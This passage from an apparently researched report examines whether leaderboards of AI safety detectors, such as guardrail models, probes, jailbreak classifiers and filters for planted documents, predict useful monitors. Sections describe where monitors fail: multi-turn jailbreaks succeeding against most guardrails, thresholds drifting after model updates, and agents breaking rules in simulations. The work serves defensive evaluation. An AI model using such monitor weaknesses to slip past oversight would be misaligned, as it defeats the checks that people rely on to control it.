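The formula can also favour having no guardrail. Attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time against Llama-3-8B alone, slightly less often than with the perplexity filter. Without a guardrail, the model has only its own safety training to resist attacks, but there is no added delay, memory use or false alarms. On the same scale it would score about 0.67, ahead of seven of the 13 guardrails.

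The average also hides a weakness shared by 12 of the 13 setups. An attack that spreads a harmful request over several messages succeeded against each of them at least 85% of the time. Wang and colleagues say that the best choice depends on the deployment, and they publish the separate scores. Someone worried about long conversations would learn more from the results for that attack than from the overall ranking.

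## What researchers and companies adopt, and why

Adopting a detector can mean citing it in a paper, using it as a baseline, downloading it or running it in a product. A detector adopted in one of these ways may not be adopted in the others. A researcher may cite a detector only to criticise it, and a company may run one without mentioning it publicly. A leaderboard could affect some kinds of adoption and not others, so evidence that a high rank attracts citations wouldn't show that it attracts customers.

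Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether leaderboards affect which detection methods get adopted. Such a test would compare a guardrail model's downloads before and after its rank changed, or count how often papers use a detector as a baseline before and after it appears on a leaderboard. The available evidence comes from studies of what popular benchmarks and models have in common, some small sets of interviews, and developers' accounts of how they chose a monitor. Most of it concerns benchmarks or language models rather than detectors.

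### Citations, known authors and working code

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for every benchmark on jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. They found 31 and collected 382 other papers on the same topics for comparison. Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's code, giving up if it didn't work within four hours.

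Twelve of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without changes. The paper's other percentages imply that nine more ran after repairs, three never ran, and seven had either no public code or only data. The paper also says that 61% need modifications, but that figure includes the benchmarks with nothing to run. Some repairs could affect later results. When an update to OpenAI's software library broke several benchmarks, one tester rewrote the affected code and the other patched the library, so two papers that name the same benchmark may have run slightly different tests.

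No central record shows who uses a benchmark, so the team measured adoption mainly by citations per day since release. Benchmarks with runnable code had a higher citation rate than those with no accessible code, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.004). Comparisons between benchmarks with working code and those with broken code were inconclusive.

Benchmarks also tended to have a higher citation rate when their most prominent author had a higher h-index (a correlation of 0.71). An h-index of 20 means that 20 of a person's papers have at least 20 citations each. Automatic measures of code quality had no significant correlation with adoption, but the study compared at most 27 sets of code, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

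Benchmarks by famous authors may attract citations because of the authors' names alone, or because the benchmarks are better. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. They tested 11 factors besides code, from the number of authors to the ranking of their universities, but not a method's place on a leaderboard. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use. Their correlation with GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, was only 0.47 when both were counted per day.

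The link between code and citations also appears outside safety research. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, examined papers accepted at five leading machine-learning and vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. Papers with public code averaged more than twice as many citations as those without. They also counted how often projects acknowledged earlier code, which is better evidence of use than a citation. The most acknowledged 20% of projects received 81.5% of the acknowledgements. Leaderboards could produce this concentration, but so could researchers building on whatever their colleagues already use.

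### Baselines and reviewers

Peer review may lead researchers to use leaderboards. If reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing method, authors have to find out which method that is, and a leaderboard is a convenient place to look.

For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in computer science about how they choose language models. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with the state of the art. None of the other five reported that pressure. This difference between fields is based on very few people, who were recruited through the University of Waterloo and participants' contacts.

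Leaderboards had little direct influence on which models the study's eight participants used. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. The paper concludes that all eight distrusted leaderboards but kept using them, which is hard to reconcile with one participant's comment about model rankings, "I've never checked it". The interviewers showed participants examples of leaderboards, so some of the distrust may have been a first impression. The paper's more modest finding, that three participants used rankings to narrow their search before testing models themselves, is easier to believe.

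Leaderboards may influence even people who choose a model on a colleague's advice, since the colleague may have found it on a leaderboard. An interview with the person who took the advice wouldn't reveal that.

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against them. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. One research team leader said that an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark "won't get published". This gives researchers a strong reason to know the current top score, but they can find it in recent papers as easily as on a leaderboard.

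A leaderboard table sometimes directly determines which baselines a detection paper uses. RankOOD, for example, copied its rows for older detectors from OpenOOD. It copied low-ranked detectors along with high-ranked ones, so being in the table was enough for the low-ranked ones to be included. MSP, the simplest of them, still appears in new papers although many later methods beat it, presumably because readers expect to see it.

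### What download counts can show

Download counts cover only detectors that people distribute as files, mainly guardrail models and judges such as HHEM. Perplexity and semantic entropy are formulas that anyone can program, and a probe such as SAPLMA must be trained separately for each backbone model. These methods could be widely used without appearing in download counts.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 models on Hugging Face and compared the top 10% by monthly downloads with the bottom 80% on 31 features. The popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. A classifier using such features told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.86.

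The classifier's features didn't include leaderboard rank. The closest was whether a model's page reported test results in a standard format. Rank could still matter even though the classifier succeeded without it, because the developers of highly ranked models may also write longer descriptions. Hugging Face also lets visitors sort models by downloads, so a model with an early lead in downloads may keep attracting users because it ranks near the top, whatever its accuracy.

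Automated systems can inflate download counts, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) also warns, and they may have inflated HHEM's. In Wu and colleagues' data, downloads correlated at only 0.36 with likes, which users have to give deliberately.

Discussions on Hugging Face suggest that benchmark scores are one of many things users consider when choosing a model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found that scores were still "important references for model selection", but that users doubted scores they couldn't reproduce. Restrictive licences, limited access and trouble getting a model to run were common obstacles. Users might therefore shortlist a model for its good score, then reject it because of its licence. These discussions were about general-purpose models, but a company choosing a guardrail model faces the same obstacles.

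*What's documented in AI?* (2024) tested experimentally whether documentation affects model downloads. Researchers wrote detailed descriptions for 42 Hugging Face models that had little or no documentation. In the second of two batches, average weekly downloads were 29.0% higher in the three weeks after the descriptions were added than in the three weeks before (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). Similar models without new descriptions showed no significant change.

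Researchers can't assign ranks to models in the same way, but they could use sudden changes in a leaderboard. For example, gpt-oss-120b's hallucination rate jumped when Vectara switched to new articles, while the model available for download stayed the same. If its downloads then fell compared with those of similar models, that would be fairly good evidence that the leaderboard affected downloads. The same method would work for guardrail models whenever a benchmark adds a dataset that changes their ranking.

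### Tests inside companies

Most of the product and policy staff Hardy and colleagues interviewed wanted more than a benchmark score before making an important decision. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. One software developer had never seen anyone decide for or against a launch because of a benchmark. A scientist who built safety tests said public benchmarks were unsuitable because their employer had its own safety policy. A public ranking of guardrail models has the same limitation for a company whose definition of unsafe content differs from the one used in the ranking.

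The study's tally suggests that benchmarks play a larger role than the software developer's remark implies. The researchers labelled 10 interview passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a decision influenced by one, and only 2 as describing no influence. The tally counts passages, not people, and some of the benchmarks were the companies' own.

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. The participants from industry said their companies checked deployed systems with deliberate attacks by testers, usage records and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. The developers often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks, and only one had updated a benchmark after publishing it. Five people, recruited mainly from the interviewers' own professional network, can't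 represent the industry, but their account is consistent with what Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published about choosing monitors.

### How Anthropic chose a monitor

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses classifiers to block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early system refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that the extra refusals and cost limited the system's use in practice.

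They compared four later systems on three measures:

| System | Cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found by testers | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
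| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic designed the last system for production. A probe reads the hidden states that Claude produces anyway, so checking every conversation takes almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system blocks or allows the reply based on a weighted average of the two scores. Its refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic.

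The clearest reason to prefer this system to the third one is that it costs about an eighth as much. It refuses slightly more traffic, and the evidence that it is harder to break is weak. Testers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, but at the third system's rate they would have found between one and two, so the difference could easily be luck.

None of the three measures comes from a public leaderboard, but the team did use WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to set the thresholds for several of its comparisons. It chose thresholds at which each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

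### How Google DeepMind chose a probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice at Google DeepMind, where researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared baseline probes from published papers with new designs and with Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. The main tests used Google's own data, including real traffic with personal information removed.

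The team combined the results into a weighted average of error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would affect many ordinary users. A false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity counted less than a missed attack. Some of the 16 detectors scored as follows:

| Detector | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Attacks missed in long inputs | Weighted error | Rank |
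| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% | 1 |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% | 6 |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% | 9 |
| Linear probe, averaged over the input | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% | 13 |
| Attention probe scored by its highest tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.93% | 15 |

The team needed new designs because long inputs could contain up to about a million tokens, and a short harmful request has almost no effect on an average over that many. The selected probe scores ten tokens at a time and uses the highest score. The detector in the last row missed the fewest attacks overall, but it ranks 15th because it flagged almost half of the ordinary long inputs.

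For further experiments, the team selected the probe that came sixth in its own ranking of detectors. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error in this table, despite statements elsewhere in the paper that the best probe beats it. But the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Another probe had a slightly lower error than the selected one, but its results were much less certain. Sending about 8% of inputs from the selected probe to Flash gave a lower error than either achieved alone, though the margins of error were wide.

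A public test could have led the researchers to choose the ordinary attention probe instead. That probe did very well on public datasets with similar training and test data, but it missed most of the attacks in Google's long inputs. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini, though those probes may differ from the one they selected in the paper.

Neither company's main comparison includes a public guardrail model such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, so the accounts are not evidence that anyone considered a public ranking and rejected it. Both companies had the staff and data to build detectors for their own models, and no public leaderboard could have ranked those detectors. Published research still gave them designs to start from. For example, one of Google's baselines came from an earlier Anthropic study.

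Smaller companies have more reason to consult a leaderboard, because few of them can train a probe, hire people to attack it for 1,700 hours, or test it on millions of real conversations. But there is no comparable account of how a smaller company chose its monitor.

### Whether tables steer choices or record them

Leaderboards may change what people adopt, or they may mostly list methods that would have spread anyway. It is hard to tell which, because detectors with working code are easier both for other researchers to use and for a benchmark's maintainers to include. Detectors on a leaderboard would therefore be more popular than those left off, even if nobody read it.

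Benchmark tables probably have some effect on which baselines researchers choose. Reviewers ask for comparisons, and a table gives authors a ready-made list of older methods with results. This mainly helps detectors that are in the table, wherever they rank. Researchers could check this by comparing detectors that a benchmark included with those it left out, choosing detectors of similar age, with working code and equally prominent authors. If the included ones became more common as baselines only after the table appeared, the table probably contributed.

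Published accounts suggest that cost, false alarms on real traffic and how well a monitor holds up against the company's own testers are enough to explain which monitors large AI companies choose, without considering public leaderboard rank.

A poor rank on a leaderboard might also keep people from trying a detector that would have suited them. The interviews about benchmarks suggest that people reject detectors for low scores more readily than they approve them for high ones. Studies of popular methods would miss these cases, so researchers would have to ask people which detectors they rejected, and why.

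## Whether a high rank predicts a useful monitor

Most tables rank detectors by AUROC or F1, and neither score measures how many harmful requests a detector catches when false alarms have to be rare.

### A hundred harmful requests in a million

Suppose a company receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and has to choose between two detectors. Detector A has an AUROC of about 0.95 and detector B about 0.85, so a table sorted by AUROC puts A well ahead. This is how they do at two thresholds each:

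| Detector | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| A | 0.01% | 20 | about 100 | 17% |
| B | 1% | 70 | about 10,000 | 0.7% |
| B | 0.01% | 60 | about 100 | 38% |

If the company's reviewers can handle only about 100 false alarms a day, B catches 60 harmful requests and A catches 20. A can catch 90, but only by raising about 10,000 false alarms.

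AUROC doesn't show this because it is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% cover a hundredth of the curve's width, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area. A's lead comes almost entirely from thresholds that this company would never use.

A very high AUROC does guarantee something. At a false-positive rate of f,

detection rate ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f

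An AUROC of 0.999 guarantees that a detector catches at least 90% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. An AUROC of 0.95 guarantees at least 50% at a 10% false-positive rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any at 1%. At a 0.01% false-positive rate, the AUROC must be above 0.9999 to guarantee that the detector catches any harmful requests.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases that are positive. In an example from *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents that go rogue, the base rate is 8.1%. One monitor, a language model acting as a judge, caught 95.4% of the positive cases with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, so 60% of its alerts were correct. Another, which looks for fixed patterns, caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless cases. Only 9% of its alerts were correct, hardly better than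 picking cases at random. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate, but it seems high for most products. At a base rate of one in 10,000, as in the company's traffic, only about one in 590 of the language model's alerts would be correct.

### A high F1 for flagging everything

F1 can mislead because it depends on how much of the test is harmful. If that share is π, a program that flags everything has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

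F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to R-Judge, a benchmark in which language models judge whether saved records of agents' actions are unsafe. R-Judge labels 52.7% of its 571 records unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models compared, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

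The models above that line aren't necessarily good either. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 96% of them, yet the paper's other figures imply that its F1 was also about 0.70. Balanced accuracy separates the two, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. The program that flags everything scores 0.5 on that measure.

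Balanced accuracy wouldn't help the company with a million requests choose a detector. It favours A at the 1% threshold (0.945) over B at the 0.01% threshold (0.80), because A's 10,000 false alarms barely lower its score. F1 also favours A, by 0.94 to 0.75, on a test where half the requests are harmful. On the company's real traffic, at the same thresholds, F1 is 0.02 for A and 0.46 for B.

### Detection at strict thresholds

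The same reversal happens with real detectors. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, compared language models that classify a text immediately with the same models reasoning first. They used nine tests of unsafe prompts and responses and six of hallucination. For each model, they took the probability it gave to the "unsafe" or "hallucinated" label as the score, then set the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of the harmless items. These are some of their averages:

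| Model and task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | AUROC, direct | AUROC, reasoning | Caught at 1%, direct | Caught at 1%, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 0.884 | 0.855 | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 80.5% | 81.8% | 0.879 | 0.882 | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 71.9% | 83.0% | 0.843 | 0.876 | 46.5% | 35.4% |
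| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4% | 85.8% | 0.889 | 0.921 | 51.8% | 39.2% |

In the first row, the version with the higher AUROC also does better at the strict threshold, so only choosing by accuracy would lead to the wrong version. In the other three rows, the reasoning version has higher accuracy and AUROC but catches fewer positive cases.

Chegini and colleagues argue that this happens because reasoning pushes a model's confidence towards the extremes. In one of their examples, a model first gave a harmless prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe, then reached 99% by the end of its reasoning. Such mistakes score as high as truly harmful prompts, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes many of the harmful prompts.

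Reasoning sometimes helps. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the hallucinations at the 1% limit with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the two scores increased the share caught to 79.2%. But averaging isn't reliable. On the safety tests with Qwen2.5-32B, it caught 33.0%, less than the 36.1% caught without reasoning.

The form of the score also matters. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, without reasoning, it caught 10.0% of unsafe items at the 1% limit, compared with 30.6% when the team used the label's probability. One likely reason is that models repeat a few round numbers. If 3% of harmless prompts get a confidence of 95, a threshold of 95 exceeds the 1% limit, and a higher threshold may miss most of the harmful prompts.

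Even a 1% false-positive rate is lenient for a busy service. At 0.1%, the fine-tuned Llama caught 19.8% of the unsafe items when it answered directly and 3.7% when it reasoned. Few public tests are large enough to measure much lower rates. JailbreakBench, for example, has only 100 harmless requests. If a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms a day for the company above.

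A large sample of ordinary conversations allows a stricter comparison, in which every classifier refuses the same small share of them. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and found that their best probe stopped more attacks than the smallest of their separate classifiers and almost as many as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. A leaderboard could use the same method without knowing how common attacks are in any company's traffic, if a similar refusal rate suits its readers.

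### When the scores move and the threshold stays

A monitor can also fail because its scores change after someone has set the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, harmful documents score 0.9, and harmless ones score 0.1. If the harmful documents' scores later fall to 0.4, the monitor flags none of them, even though its AUROC is still a perfect 1.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested filters that check documents before a language model reads them and remove any planted to mislead the model. On one set of planted documents, their own filter missed none. On an altered version of the set, it still had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its original threshold. With a new threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it would have missed 32.1%. Most of the failure therefore came from the threshold, although the ranking had also become worse.

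The researchers tested their own filter, with only 40 questions per test, so the size of the drop may not be typical. They also found problems in other filters. One called DRS used a threshold that should have flagged 1% of legitimate documents, but it flagged an average of 10.3% across four collections. Of the 21 published evaluations of such defences they reviewed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Only one of the 21 reported AUROC or a similar measure, so readers couldn't have checked how well most of these filters ranked documents either.

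Updating the backbone model can change a detector's scores even if the inputs stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained a probe on each model's hidden states and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later or further-trained version without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 comparisons covering 16 updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

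The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the basic version. The company with a million requests a day would get about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, 79.1% instead of 39.6%. Between two instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B, detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Someone who monitored only AUROC would probably have dismissed both changes as minor.

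Many of the 18 comparisons started from a basic model without instruction training, which few companies would offer to users. Of the eight that started from an instruction-following model, the false-positive rate doubled in one and fell by more than half in another. Routine updates may therefore change the rate this much less often than the overall count suggests, but a one-in-four chance would still justify a check after every update.

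The check takes little work. A company can keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the updated model and count how many the old threshold now flags. Across different layers of the models in the first half of the study, this count detected about 94% of the large shifts, while a rule based on AUROC detected about 2%. Setting a new threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it. Detection may not recover fully, however. After the first Mistral update, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% originally.

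### False alarms and the people who use the system

The false-positive rate also depends on who is using the system. Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. A homework app and a research laboratory could therefore use the same classifier at the same threshold and see very different false-positive rates. The team found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, so the problem may shrink somewhat as classifiers improve.

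Local politics and slang can have a similar effect. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a guardrail model they built at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom. They write from field experience that false positives "can substantially degrade user experience and increase maintenance costs". They give no figures from live use, but they compared guardrail models on 665 Taiwanese prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations and an online forum.

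Qwen3Guard ranked first or near the top in several of the jailbreak tests, and in strict mode it had the highest F1 of the existing models. In that mode it also flagged 21 of the 532 safe prompts (3.9%), 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a chatbot to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, which the Taiwanese annotators considered legitimate. TWGuard flagged one safe prompt and caught 94% of the unsafe ones.

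TWGuard had an advantage on the test because its training data came from the same sources and annotators. A company elsewhere might want a monitor to flag some of the political prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged. But a Taiwanese buyer could not have predicted this kind of false alarm from a high average on international benchmarks.

### Whether better detection makes agents safer

Even accurate alerts are useful only if they lead to better outcomes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with guardrails that forecast the consequences of an agent's next action. Four language models acted as agents in two simulated settings, digital office work and household tasks. Each agent worked without forecasts, with forecasts it could request, and with mandatory checks that blocked risky actions until the agent revised them.

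| Agent | Office safety score, without → with checks | Office task completion, without → with checks | Household tasks completed safely, without → with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

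Mandatory checks made all four agents safer at office work, though two completed noticeably fewer tasks. In the household tests, only Gemini completed more tasks safely. Optional forecasts were less useful, and two agents had lower office safety scores with them than without. The mandatory checks also used about 6.3 times as many tokens per office task and 3.2 times as many per household task.

The team tested the forecasts separately on saved records of agents' actions. Because most actions were harmless and easy to classify, some models had high overall accuracy even though they missed many of the risky ones. Other models had lower accuracy but caught risky actions more consistently. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy could therefore rank the less useful forecaster first.

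Basing the feedback on real results instead of forecasts didn't help. The team got these results by running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the office environment. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary forecasts, and task completion fell to 78.3. Knowing the result of one action did not prevent the agent from breaking a rule later.

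Useless forecasts sometimes appeared to improve safety. Replacing the forecast's content with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score by 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Completely reversing the forecasts brought the safety score to 90.1 but cut task completion to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has fewer opportunities to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

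These results cover one kind of guardrail in simulations, and the experiments with altered forecasts mainly tested one agent. They don't show that detectors in general fail to prevent harm. The gains on office tasks suggest that blocking an action can help, and does so more reliably than advising the agent.

### The case for AUROC

AUROC still has an advantage for a public leaderboard because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate. The leaderboard's maintainers can't know how common harmful requests will be for each reader, or how many false alarms each reader can handle. If a detector works equally well at two companies, but harmful requests are ten times as common at one, its precision and F1 will differ while its AUROC stays the same. AUROC is also less noisy than a detection rate at a strict threshold, because that rate may depend on a handful of false alarms.

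A detector's bad threshold is also easier to fix than its bad ranking of requests. Shire and Kim restored the false-positive rate using only stored harmless prompts, but no threshold can separate harmful from harmless requests if the detector gives both similar scores.

Some monitors don't need a strict first threshold because a larger classifier checks whatever the first detector flags, as in Anthropic's production system. Suppose the company with a million requests added a second classifier after detector A, set at its 1% threshold. The second classifier would receive about 10,000 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones. If it caught 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the company would catch 81 harmful requests with about 100 false alarms. Using B at 1% as the first detector would catch only 63, so A, which has the higher AUROC, would be the better choice in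 this setup. The second classifier might do worse than this, since it would receive only requests that the first detector had already flagged.

AUROC depends on the kinds of requests in the traffic, even though it doesn't depend on the base rate. For example, a classifier that often mistakes GPQA's chemistry questions, which are harmless, for dangerous ones will have a lower AUROC on a test that includes many of them. Comparisons between sites are fair only if the sites get similar kinds of harmful and harmless requests.

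### Benchmark ranks and live results

No published study appears to compare the benchmark ranks of several safety detectors with how well they worked in live use. The closest is Google DeepMind's comparison of probes, which used some real traffic but took place before deployment.

Studies of other software give conflicting answers. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compared code review tools on a fixed test and in real use, and the two rankings largely agreed. The one partial exception, Qodo, came fifth on the fixed test and tenth in real use, but 66% of its real-use data came from an older version that scored 13 points lower.

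*LiveHouse-TS* (2026) ranks eight forecasting models on three fixed benchmarks and on a live one that keeps adding new data. Chronos-2 ranked first on all three fixed benchmarks, with TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 behind it. On the live benchmark, Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 ranked highest, and Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 ranked lowest. Agreement between the fixed benchmarks therefore did not guarantee that any of them predicted the live order.

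*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper about AI agents, proposes judging leaderboards by how well their ranks predict ranks on new data. The mildest version of the test splits an existing benchmark at random and checks whether ranks on one part predict ranks on the other. Both parts contain the same kinds of items, so passing is only weak evidence that the ranks will hold on new data, but failing would be a serious problem.

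A study of this kind would need a fair number of detectors. In the same audit that examined R-Judge, Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two measures of safety, using only seven models. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, and about a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Harmful requests are rare. If one in 10,000 requests is harmful, someone labelling random traffic would read about 10,000 to find one. A company could instead run ten guardrail models silently alongside its existing monitor, allow each one 100 alerts a day, and have people check every flagged request, which would be at most 1,000 a day. The study would miss harmful requests that none of the ten flagged, but it would show which models caught the most harmful requests for the same number of alerts, and whether those models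 also ranked highest on public leaderboards.
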